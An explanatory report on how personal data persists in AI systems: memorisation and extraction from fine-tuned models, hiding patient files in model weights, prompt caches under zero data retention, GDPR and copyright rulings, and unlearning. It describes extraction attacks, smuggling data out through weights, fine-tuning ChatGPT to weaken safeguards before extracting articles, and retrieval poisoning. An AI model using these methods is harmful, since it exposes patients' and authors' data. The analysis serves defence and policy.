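| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The emails have been public for years, so the models may already have been trained on some of the numbers before fine-tuning, which would inflate the rates. Still, the rise with repetition comes from the fine-tuning. An attacker could also often tell which numbers were right, because the model gave the correct number a higher probability than a wrong one in more than 90% of comparisons.

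In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues used 26,306 real discharge summaries from a hospital in Munich. They trained models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of each summary. Patients' names could appear in the input but not in the plans the models were trained to write. The attacker gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and, in a stronger version, also the name's first letter.

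Names leaked much less than phone numbers. Without the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B got about one name right. With the first letter, it gave a correct name about 46 times on average over several training runs, compared with 25 times before fine-tuning. The number of different correct names stayed at about 15, however. A model that had never seen the records could guess as many, presumably because some names are common. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack recovered it.

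The results of the two experiments may differ so much because the phone numbers were part of the text the models had to predict, while the hospital names were only in the input. If the clinic trained its assistant to write complete letters in the clinic's style, including names and doses, the risk would be closer to that in the phone number experiment.

Some research suggests that training adapters is safer than changing all of a model's weights. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found almost no copied text after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with LoRA adapters, and far more after full fine-tuning. But the models that Al Sahili and colleagues trained with LoRA leaked a third or more of the numbers that appeared in one training email. A general measure of copied text can be near zero even when a short number that follows a known sentence is easy to recover.

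*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found consistently low memorisation when developers trained a prompt instead of the model's weights. When they trained the weights, memorisation grew with model size.

### Later training can expose older text

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal text from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on new data to weaken its safeguards and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's original training data, not the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-scale models on some of an author's books and then tested how much of the author's other books the models reproduced.

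Further training can make memorised data easier to extract even when that isn't its aim. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) rewarded three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, for answering factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, email addresses that the models had memorised long before were easier to extract. The models never produced decoy addresses that they had not seen, so they were recalling real ones. Their reasoning and refusals had hardly changed, so the usual checks before a release would not have revealed the problem. Although the evidence covers only Enron email addresses, it is a reason for the clinic to repeat its leak tests after every further round of training, even if the new data is harmless.

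### Data hidden in weights on purpose

The memorisation described so far is a side effect of training, but someone who controls the training can also use a model to smuggle data out. For example, the clinic might forbid anyone to export patient records but let a contractor take away the finished model. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, Song and colleagues showed in 2017 that someone could manipulate a model trained on sensitive data so that it would output its training examples when given special inputs.

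*Memorization for Good* (2023) proposed storing messages in a language model as a form of encryption. In one test, GPT-2 learned to reproduce randomly ordered bytes with only 1,000 adjustable numbers. With 10,000, it stored messages of 3,000 tokens, but needed about 1,700 passes over the data.

The clinic might not notice from the model's performance that it had memorised such a message. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models memorised random strings hidden in ordinary text while getting better at predicting ordinary language.

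The contractor could also hide patient files in the weights without training the model on them. The last 16 bits of a 32-bit weight add little useful precision, so overwriting them should barely affect the model. In a model with 8 billion weights, this would make room for 16 gigabytes of files. The clinic could destroy anything hidden there by rounding the weights to 16 bits before release, but rounding would not reliably remove a message the model had learned through training.

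### Deduplication and output filters

Deduplication removes repeated texts from the training data, which addresses the best-documented cause of memorisation. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, it was enough to eliminate extraction from large sets. It is less effective for small sets. The Enron phone numbers that appeared in only one email leaked in a third or more of cases. A patient's diagnosis may also appear in ten different letters, which deduplication would not remove because the letters are not copies of each other.

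Output filters check a model's replies and block protected text. They can stop an ordinary user from receiving a copied page by accident, but they don't change the weights, so they offer no protection once someone has downloaded or stolen the model. A filter that looks for exact matches also misses slightly altered text. A filter for private records needs a list of what to block, and that list is another sensitive copy of those records.

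### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any one record. For each training example, the program calculates how the example would change the weights and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the changes from a batch of examples and mixes in random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible resulting models. The training method *M* then guarantees that

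*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · *P*(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

Szep and colleagues used values of *ε* from 2 to 8, with *δ* = 0.00001. At *ε* = 6, *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> is about 403. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the patient's phone number from a model trained without her record. With her record, the chance is at most

403 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.04%

The same setting can protect a long secret well but guarantee nothing about a short one. If a diagnosis has 100 equally likely values, the chance of guessing it without her record is already 1%, and 403 times 1% is more than 100%, so there is no effective limit. At *ε* = 2, the limit would be about 7.4%.

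The loss in performance varies a great deal. The table gives scores from Szep and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.2 1B. Each row uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Documents | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning, *ε* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying financial texts | About 30,000 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
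| Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries | 26,306 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The pathology task, with by far the fewest documents, lost the most. This is expected, because with fewer records, the noise is larger relative to what the model learns from all of them together. Private training was also harder to get right. It often needed larger batches and more time, and results varied between runs. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), however, describes the balance between privacy and usefulness as favourable when developers combine the method with LoRA.

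On the discharge summaries, private training reduced the average number of correct names in the first-letter test from 46 to 27, close to the original model's 25. With Llama 3.1 8B, it made almost no difference, and Szep and colleagues conclude that the method protects less well at that size. But the original 8B model, which had never seen the records, guessed more names correctly than either fine-tuned version. Differential privacy only limits how much a record adds to what an attacker could learn without it, so it doesn't prevent lucky guesses.

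Szep and colleagues did bring the count below that level with another method in the study. After they trained the 8B model to prefer text with the names masked, it gave 3 correct names instead of 48. This shows that the model had learned to withhold names, but the information could still be in its weights, where later training might expose it again.

Differentially private training also leaves the training records themselves unprotected and, as Staab and colleagues point out, assumes that everyone who handles them before training is trustworthy. Its guarantee applies to individual records rather than to people. If the clinic's data contains five of the patient's letters and the program treats each as a separate record, the main factor in the guarantee at *ε* = 2 grows from *e*² ≈ 7.4 to *e*¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. To protect her as a person, the clinic has to group all her letters and limit their combined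 influence. Szep and colleagues couldn't test this because their data did not show which documents belonged to the same patient.

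## Whether keeping a transformed copy counts as keeping the data

Some AI providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts and responses after a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as "a clear promise" to eligible customers.

According to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, prompt caching may hold encrypted key-value tensors on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours, even in services eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). If the clinic had a ZDR contract, the patient's note could still be on one of those machines the next morning as a key-value cache. OpenAI discloses this as a limitation of ZDR, and its caching guide gives the tensors a "maximum retention period". But OpenAI's statement that it keeps no prompts is accurate only if the cache of a prompt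 doesn't count as the prompt.

The clinic's control over the cache depends on the model. Some older models let customers choose between a cache held only in memory and one that can last 24 hours, and organisations with ZDR get the memory-only version by default. GPT-5.5 returns an error if a customer asks for memory only. A developer reported a similar error with GPT-5.6 in a forum post, *Responses API with 5.6 echoes nonsense "prompt_cache_retention": "24h"*. But OpenAI lets customers using GPT-5.6 and later models avoid the cache by choosing to save only marked passages and marking none.

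### How providers draw the line

The table compares the 2026 rules of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Google's rules are in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Microsoft's row covers the OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 that Microsoft runs on its own cloud.

| Provider | Where the cache can be | Lifetime | What the customer can turn off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Storage on the machines that run the model, encrypted | Up to 24 hours | All caching, on GPT-5.6 and later |
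| Microsoft | Memory, then storage on the same machines | Up to 24 hours | Nothing |
| Google | Memory, then durable storage, encrypted | Up to 24 hours | Durable storage alone, or all caching |
| Anthropic | Memory only | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then prompt deletion | Caching is off unless a request turns it on |

Anthropic defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the reply, which in practice means not storing them on a disk. Its prompt cache stays in memory, so the cache qualifies for ZDR. Anthropic also keeps message threads, a separate feature, only in memory. It encrypts each thread and deletes it within an hour of its last use, but ZDR doesn't cover threads. The most obvious difference is that a thread contains the conversation itself, while the cache contains numbers computed from it.

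Google has changed its wording on caching and zero data retention twice in about a year. In October 2025, Google told customers that they had to turn caching off to achieve zero data retention. By May 2026, Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* said that caching in memory "does not violate zero data retention". The October 2026 version drops that phrase and describes a second caching tier, in which Google writes key-value data to durable storage when memory runs out. Google advises customers whose policies forbid storing their data at rest to turn this tier off.

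Google classes cached data derived from prompts as "Customer Data", a contractual category with extra protections. But when customers use caching with Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, Google classes the hashes that identify cached prompts as "Service Data", which doesn't get those protections.

Microsoft's general privacy page can also mislead readers who don't know about the cache. The page describes the company's models as "stateless" and says they store no prompts or completions. That is true of the weights, which don't change when someone sends a request, but the page doesn't mention the cache that the service keeps alongside them.

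A ZDR contract also leaves out some features. OpenAI's hosted vector stores and fine-tuning service aren't eligible, so a clinic with ZDR that used them would still have embeddings and trained models on OpenAI's servers until it deleted them. Anthropic doesn't block ineligible features for ZDR customers, so a developer at the clinic could upload a patient's file through one and get no error message warning that the agreement didn't cover it. Customers normally can't use ZDR with Anthropic models that require 30 days of retention, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep exchanges that its safety systems flag.

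Covered features can leave small copies too. A developer can give Anthropic's system a schema, which describes the form a reply must take. The system compiles the schema into rules and caches them for up to 24 hours after their last use. Anthropic warns healthcare customers not to put patient information in schemas because the cached rules don't get the same protection as messages. If the clinic's software listed the patient's drugs in a schema as the only permitted answers, the cache would contain the drug names.

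### The argument that it is only computation

Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, made the case that automatic caching is not retention. Clark wrote for the gateway OpenRouter, which has an interest in the answer because it labels services as ZDR-compliant and a stricter definition would leave it with fewer to offer. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Customers who ask for zero retention want the provider not to keep their prompts.
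2. An automatic cache contains only key-value tensors and a one-way hash for finding them.
3. Nobody can practically turn those tensors back into the prompt.
4. The provider is therefore not keeping the prompt.

Clark offers some evidence for step 2. OpenRouter checked with the large cloud companies that host proprietary models and with two specialist providers, and found none that wrote text or tokens to disk. It had not yet checked every provider.

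Step 3 is much weaker. Clark describes recovery as historically "challenging or impossible", but concedes that recent work has called this assumption into question and that caches deserve protection. Luo and colleagues' calibrated collision attack recovered prompts almost perfectly when the attacker had the exact weights, which a provider always has.

Without step 3, the argument relies on the cache's short life, its encryption and the disks' location next to the processors. These are good reasons to think the risk is low, but they would apply equally to text, since a provider could encrypt the patient's note as written, put it on the same disk and delete it after 24 hours. Clark's insistence that no text or tokens reach the disk suggests that OpenRouter would count storing the note this way as retention. OpenAI also uses "retention" for encrypted text. Its Private Retention arrangement keeps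 customers' content in encrypted logs that staff may not review unless the law requires it.

Clark also argues that customers who ask for ZDR don't mean to turn off caching. This may well be true of most of them, since caching saves money and time. That is a reason to make caching the default and tell customers about it, as OpenRouter does by listing which services cache automatically, but it doesn't show that the cache contains none of their data.

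### The argument from recovery

The opposite argument is that storing a copy amounts to storing the input if someone can recover the input from it. Someone can recover a prompt from its key-value cache, so by this reasoning a provider that keeps the cache also keeps the prompt. People already reason this way about ordinary file formats. They would not accept that a clinic had erased a letter if it still had a zip file of it.

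A test based on whether "someone can recover" the data has to specify who would recover it and how much they would need to get. The provider can decrypt its own cache, but a thief who takes only the encrypted disk can't. A bill that lists 300 input tokens reveals the length of the patient's note, yet it would be strange to call the bill a copy of the note. The 16-bit embedding is a harder case. The note's wording is lost, but an attacker could often use the embedding to pick out her diagnosis from among 100, and the diagnosis is the fact most likely to harm her.

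### The argument that it depends on the holder

Under a third approach, which comes from data protection law, a copy counts as the original data for a particular holder if that holder could get the information back by means they are reasonably likely to use. Holders have different keys, models and background knowledge, so the same file can count as the patient's data when one company holds it but not when another does. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous* lists factors for judging which means are reasonably likely to be used, including cost, time, the technology available when the data is processed and how that technology is developing.

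Under this approach, ordinary prompt caching clearly counts as keeping the data. The provider has the cache, the decryption key and the model, so no one could be better equipped to reconstruct the prompts. Its servers also decrypt the cache and use the contents to answer questions every time a matching request arrives. The provider therefore routinely accesses the information, even if it has promised never to reconstruct a prompt and no employee ever reads one.

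One drawback of this approach is that whether a file counts as keeping the data can change even if the file doesn't. For example, a stored embedding that nobody knew how to invert could become readable after researchers published Vec2Text. Another drawback is that outsiders can't easily check what a company knows or which models it can run, so the company could understate its ability to recover the data.

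The table applies the three arguments to three stored copies. The encoder is the model that produced the embedding.

| Stored copy | If only the format matters | If anyone's ability to recover it matters | If the holder's means matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted key-value cache | Not kept | Kept, because the provider can decrypt it | Kept by the provider, but not by a thief with only the disk |
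| Hash of a phone number | Not kept | Kept, because anyone can try every number | Kept by almost any holder, unless the hash used a secret key |
| Embedding without its encoder | Not kept | Kept, if anyone has the encoder or a substitute | Kept by a holder who can query the encoder or has matching texts |

A hashed phone number is the clearest case against judging by format. There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion hashes per second would try them all in ten seconds. Google's decision to treat cache hashes as service data is reasonable for long, unpredictable prompts, but less so for a prompt made up of the clinic's standard instructions followed by a patient's phone number. Anyone who had the hash and knew the instructions and the hashing method could test every possible number.

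Whether keeping an embedding counts as keeping the data depends largely on how hard the encoder is to find. If the clinic used a popular commercial model, a database host could open an account and query it, so it would matter little that the host had no copy of its own. A secret rotation would make the text harder to recover, but the host could still group patients by subject, and so may learn something about them without recovering any words.

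### Personal data under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data, including brief storage, whether or not a company has kept the original prompt. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so a high self-harm score next to a patient number is personal data for the clinic.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed the holder's role in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The dispute followed the 2017 collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the information that linked the codes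 to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told the people who had commented about Deloitte.

The Court held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses the author's opinion. It rejected the EDPS's view that coded data is always personal. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* quotes the Court's statement that such data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". The data may be non-personal for a recipient that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people.

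The Court applied a different rule to the duty to inform people. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court assesses this duty from the viewpoint of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. The organisation may therefore have to disclose a recipient to the people whose data it collects, even if that recipient could never identify them.

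Lawyers disagree about how to read the judgment. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* concludes that the same dataset can be personal for one party and not for another. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* advises organisations to treat coded data as non-personal only when nobody in the processing chain is reasonably likely to be able to identify people. The Court's phrase "for every person" fits the first reading better. The second, stricter reading is safer for an organisation that doesn't know whether other companies in the chain can identify people.

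Suppose the clinic removes its patients' names and sends embeddings of their notes to a hosted database. The embeddings remain personal data for the clinic because it can match each one to a patient. For the host, they would be personal data only if it could realistically invert them and then work out whom the text described. If the clinic had embedded the notes before removing the names, inversion might also identify the patients, since Vec2Text recovered most full names in its test on hospital notes. In either case, the clinic should assume that it has to tell patients about the host. The Court's case concerned readable comments, so applying its reasoning to embeddings is an extrapolation.

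### Personal data in model weights

Regulators have disagreed more openly about weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. Its first thesis is that storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR because the model stores no personal data (poklaszlo, *Do large language models store personal data?*, 2024). The authority reasoned that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024).

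According to IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?*, this view means that people's rights over their data can't apply to the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* adds that people can still ask for information, correction or deletion concerning a system's inputs and outputs. The patient could object if the clinic's assistant revealed her diagnosis, but she couldn't demand that anyone remove it from the weights.

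Hamburg's description may be right for most of the text a large model trains on, since no one has been able to extract any trace of that text. But treating it as a general rule conflicts with the results of Al Sahili and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reproduced phone numbers from single emails. If a model completes a particular person's email with the correct number, it is associated with that person in every sense that matters to them.

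Other authorities have left more room for such cases. In October 2024, the authority in another German state, Baden-Württemberg, noted that numbers used to encode data can identify a person. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from a system's output.

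The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a similar position that December in Opinion 28/2024. *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, from Germany's federal authority (BfDI), summarises the EDPB's position as being that models trained on personal data may contain personal data. The opinion requires a case-by-case assessment. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about people, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

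The federal authority went further than Hamburg in July 2025, stating that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). Neither Hamburg's paper nor the EDPB's opinion binds a court, but the opinion is the better guide to what regulators will expect because it is their joint position. Under the opinion, the clinic would need evidence from extraction tests before calling a model trained on its records anonymous.

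*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, proposed judging whether a model contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write its prompts and can see its output. Under this approach, the clinic's model could contain personal data for a receptionist who knows how the letters are worded, but not for a stranger who never gets a useful reply.

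### Two copyright rulings

Copyright law has a similar dispute over whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. Two courts reached apparently opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London. One of its claims was that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge rejected the claim. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model which doesn't store or reproduce the works isn't one.

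In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. A regional court in Munich held that the lyrics were present in the models' weights and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models held the lyrics only as numerical parameters. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover this memorisation.

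The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the models could output the lyrics and inferred that the lyrics must be in the weights. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, and didn't try to prove that the finished model contained them. A court that follows both rulings could find that a model contains one work and not another, which fits the evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

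Both rulings come from courts of first instance. In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies. The Munich judgment was also open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

### What survives when the source is deleted

If the patient asks the clinic to erase her note and the clinic deletes only the original text, the copies made from it remain.

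| Copy | After the clinic deletes the source text |
|---|---|
| Provider's text log | Usually expires within 30 days, but flagged exchanges can last longer |
| Embedding | Stays in the index and its backups until the clinic deletes it there |
| Key-value cache | Expires by itself, because customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't clear it |
| Compressed context | Stays until the clinic deletes it |
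| Adapter or fine-tuned model | Stays until the clinic deletes it |
| Weights of a general model | Stay for as long as anyone keeps the model |

The clinic can delete an embedding easily if it is stored with the note's identifier. Duplicates are harder to find, for example if a doctor pasted the note into another document. Before erasing the text, the clinic can embed it and search the index for near matches, which is the same candidate test an attacker would use. The clinic should also keep a list of the identifiers of deleted records, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring the embeddings back. These identifiers should be random, not hashes of names or phone numbers, because hashes would be another copy of the data that someone could recover by guessing.

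Fine-tuning separates the copies even more. OpenAI stores uploaded training files separately from fine-tuning jobs, so deleting a file doesn't delete the model trained on it. Microsoft lets customers delete their fine-tuned models at any time. To know which models to delete, the clinic needs a record of which notes were used to train each one.

The clinic can also delete a patient's data by encrypting every copy with a key used only for her and later destroying the key. This makes all the copies unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. This works only if the clinic controls the key and nobody has kept a decrypted version. Google doesn't support customers' own keys for its durable prompt cache, so the clinic would have to wait up to 24 hours for an entry to expire.

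### What unlearning can show

Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing a record's influence from a model's weights after training. If *M* is the training method, *D* the training data, *x* the patient's note and *U* the unlearning procedure, then for any set *S* of possible models, perfect unlearning means that

*P*(*U*(*M*(*D*), *x*) ∈ *S*) = *P*(*M*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*)

Unlearning a patient's note must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the note would. Retraining from scratch without the note meets this standard by definition, as long as no other training text contains the note or was derived from it. Retraining a large general model is far too expensive to do for one patient.

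Developers who plan ahead can reduce the retraining that a deletion requires. The clinic might divide 20,000 letters into ten groups, train one small model on each and combine their predictions. If a patient withdrew one letter, the clinic would retrain only the model for that letter's group, on the remaining 1,999 letters. But each model would learn from fewer examples, so the combined system might perform worse than a single model trained on all the letters.

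An adapter makes exact deletion even easier, because the clinic can discard it and train a new one on the same shared model without the patient's note. This is a good reason to keep private records out of a model's main weights.

Most other methods are approximate. A developer adjusts the existing weights to make the note less likely, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. They then have to show that it worked, usually with extraction and membership tests. If the adjusted model still writes the patient's unusual case number after a short prompt, the method has failed. Even if it doesn't, the number may still be in the weights, where another prompt or further training could expose it.

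A correct answer doesn't always mean that unlearning failed either, because it may be a lucky guess, like some of the patients' names in the study by Szep and colleagues. A fair test therefore compares the adjusted model with one trained without the note, though unlearning was meant to avoid the expense of that training. Developers can train the comparison model for a small adapter, but for a large model they may have to test the method on smaller models and assume that the result also holds for the large one.

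To test whether a model still reveals the patient's phone number, someone has to keep the number at least until the test is over. An auditor can't tell from the finished weights alone whether her note was used in training, because training with and without it could in principle produce the same model. The auditor would need records of how the developer trained the model. If the clinic retrained its adapter without the note and kept such records, it could truthfully tell the patient that her note played no part in the new adapter. If it only adjusted the old weights, it could tell her only which attempts to extract the note had failed.

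## Why some forms of storage have been studied less than others

Papers on leaks from AI systems often describe their subject as neglected. In 2025, Luo and colleagues called the privacy risks of key-value caches "underexplored". *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first end-to-end survey of security in such systems and compared it with five earlier surveys. Researchers have a reason to call a subject neglected, since a gap in the literature justifies a new paper. Embeddings and model weights have not been neglected. Direct reading of caches was neglected until recently, and compressed contexts and adapters made from a single document still seem to be.

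### The literature on each stored form

Research on what embeddings leak goes back to at least 2020, when *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* appeared. Raelijohn and colleagues review six attacks, published between 2023 and 2026, that turn embeddings back into text. One of them, GEIA, trains a language model to write the sentence directly from its embedding, without Vec2Text's rounds of correction. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compare eleven earlier surveys of language model security. At least seven discuss weaknesses in embeddings, and one, by Nie and colleagues, covers only those weaknesses.

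Researchers who study retrieval systems pay more attention to tampering than to disclosure. In a chart of this literature by Mu and colleagues, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text in the database, accounts for 28.4% and work on preserving privacy for 10.4%. The survey covers 152 papers, but these percentages can't be shares of all 152, because the chart's figure for general defences, 14.9%, doesn't match any whole number of papers out of 152. All three percentages would fit a total of 67. The privacy figure counts only defences, so it doesn't show how many papers attack embeddings.

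Timing leaks from key-value caches and direct reading of the caches' contents have fairly separate literatures. Work on timing leaks dates from 2024 and soon included an audit of 17 commercial providers. Work on direct reading came later. Luo and colleagues, who presented their attacks in February 2026, found that research on inverting a model's internal states "often overlooks the KV-cache". An earlier defence called KV-Shield shuffled the cache's contents, but Luo and colleagues criticise it for always using the same shuffle and for not working with the way most current models record word positions.

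Other groups have since taken up the problem. Yi and colleagues broke the defence that Luo and colleagues proposed, and *Here is a GIFT* and *Cachemir* describe other ways to protect caches. The word "underexplored" is therefore out of date for laboratory attacks, although only a few groups have published such attacks.

Researchers have studied memorisation in model weights extensively, and there are established tests for extraction and membership. Some of this work covers adapters, because researchers often use LoRA when they study fine-tuning on private records. But for compressed contexts, and for adapters that a hypernetwork generates from one patient's file, the closest published attacks address other threats.

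The evidence for a gap here is the absence of known attacks, which is weaker evidence than a systematic count would be. The recent surveys don't settle the matter, because an attack on a Cartridge might fall outside the scope of all three. Mu and colleagues cover retrieval systems, Singh and colleagues cover ten risks to web applications, and Noor and colleagues cover the running of models in data centres.

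### Mistaken beliefs and separate fields

A common explanation for the gaps is that people think vectors are unreadable and so see nothing to study. The belief itself is well documented. Raelijohn and colleagues wrote that people often assume embeddings are safe to expose because they are "only numerical values". Clark made a similar argument about caches, and the developers of one compression method compared gist tokens to encrypted memory.

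The idea that this belief has held back research is an inference, and the pattern of research counts against it. Raelijohn and colleagues describe the belief in connection with embeddings, which are among the most studied of these forms. A widespread false belief can even attract researchers, because disproving it makes a good paper. The belief probably better explains why organisations protect vectors carelessly.

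A better explanation for the late start on caches is that privacy research has been separate from the engineering of model servers. Noor and colleagues reviewed nine earlier surveys and found that those on trustworthiness examine safety measures in "algorithmic isolation". These surveys largely ignore practical constraints, such as how quickly a service has to reply and what happens when several customers' caches share a machine. Noor and colleagues use this gap to justify their own survey, but a gap in surveys doesn't prove that the separation delayed experiments.

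One plausible reason why caches have been studied less than embeddings is that the research takes more resources. To invert embeddings, a researcher needs an account with an embedding service and a few graphics processors. To show that a defence for caches is practical, they also need a realistic server and realistic traffic. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* measured the delay when a server keeps every user's cache separate. The wait for the first word of a reply rose by 2.3% to 8.9% with a model of 13 billion weights, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with one of 70 billion. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would underestimate the delay for larger ones. The need for such resources may help explain why the team behind the first broad study of direct cache reading included two researchers from Huawei, which runs its own cloud service.

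### Closed systems and convenient experiments

Outsiders can't inspect commercial providers' servers, and at least one paper limits its scope for a related reason. *CachePrune*, from May 2026, covers only side channels and leaves exposed caches to future work, because in real services the cache "remains internal and not directly observable". That describes what attackers can see, but the people who administer the storage can observe the cache directly.

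Researchers can also develop attacks without access to closed systems. Luo and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both did so using public models on their own machines. Such tests can't show how exposed real services are. Outsiders can time a provider's replies, but they can't check whether the provider encrypts every cache, how many employees can read one, or whether two customers' caches share the same secrets. Secrecy therefore explains the lack of evidence about deployed systems better than it explains a lack of attacks.

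Even for embeddings, researchers know less than the number of papers suggests, because many experiments use short texts and give the attacker generous access. Vec2Text's best result, the 2026 tests on newer commercial models and SipIt's recoveries from hidden states all involved texts no longer than a long sentence. Raelijohn and colleagues write that attacks on embeddings often rely on strong assumptions. Every attack they compare needs either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

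These limits are easy to document, but we can only infer why researchers accept them. Short texts take fewer resources to test and give higher success rates, which may make the results easier to publish. Whatever the reason, the patient's 300-token note, in an index whose embedding model the thief has not yet identified, is a much less studied target than one would expect from the number of papers.

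### New methods and methods not yet in use

Storage methods may also change faster than researchers can test them. Noor and colleagues document this lag in surveys. One survey of ways to speed up language models selected 65 papers from 983 but stopped at the end of 2023, so it missed most of the current techniques for storing and moving caches. Attacks can become outdated too. Solving directly for a cache's input became outdated when models began to share keys and values between attention heads, and researchers caught up by matching candidate tokens instead.

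Newness is a good explanation for why generated adapters have been studied less, because *Doc-to-LoRA* and the Internalizer both date from 2026. It doesn't explain the lack of research on compressed contexts in general. Gist tokens and ICAE were introduced in 2023, the same year as Vec2Text. Over the next three years, researchers published at least four more attacks on embeddings, but apparently none on a store of gist tokens or memory slots.

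A simpler explanation is that researchers study what organisations already use. Embeddings were in commercial databases when Vec2Text appeared, and the first timing attacks on shared caches came in 2024, when several large providers introduced prompt caching. None of the learned compression methods is known to be in commercial use. This explanation is also an inference, but if researchers do test attacks only after deployment, the first clinics to store compressed patient files will do so before anyone has tested how well those files resist attack.

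### What the security frameworks name

Most organisations don't follow this research and rely on published frameworks to decide what to protect. OWASP (2026), a non-profit group known for its lists of common software risks, released a new top ten for language model applications in August. The previous version of its entry on vectors, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, lists inversion and leaks between customers who share a vector database, but not key-value caches, compressed contexts or adapters. Invicti, a company that sells security software, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry moved from eighth to ninth place in the new edition and that its scope did not change.

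The 2025 entry recommends access controls, checks on data sources, review of combined datasets, and logging. These measures can restrict access to the vectors or detect misuse, but none protects vectors that a thief has already copied.

The drop to ninth place is weak evidence about the size of the danger. Invicti reports that three-quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from a collection of 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. If a thief copies an index and inverts it on their own computer, the theft may never appear in such a database. The incident counts were also misleading for prompt injection, the top-ranked risk. Used alone, they would have removed it from the list, which OWASP attributes to organisations' efforts to defend against it.

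Broader entries in the 2026 list cover some of what the vector entry omits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes "sensitive information disclosure" as the exposure of confidential data "through an unauthorized channel", which could include a stolen cache. In the typical case, data that users enter into a model later appears in its replies. Another entry, "hidden context exposure", covers material that a model can read but the user can't, such as instructions and retrieved text. It would apply if the clinic's assistant revealed a compressed patient file in a reply, but less clearly if someone copied that file from a disk.

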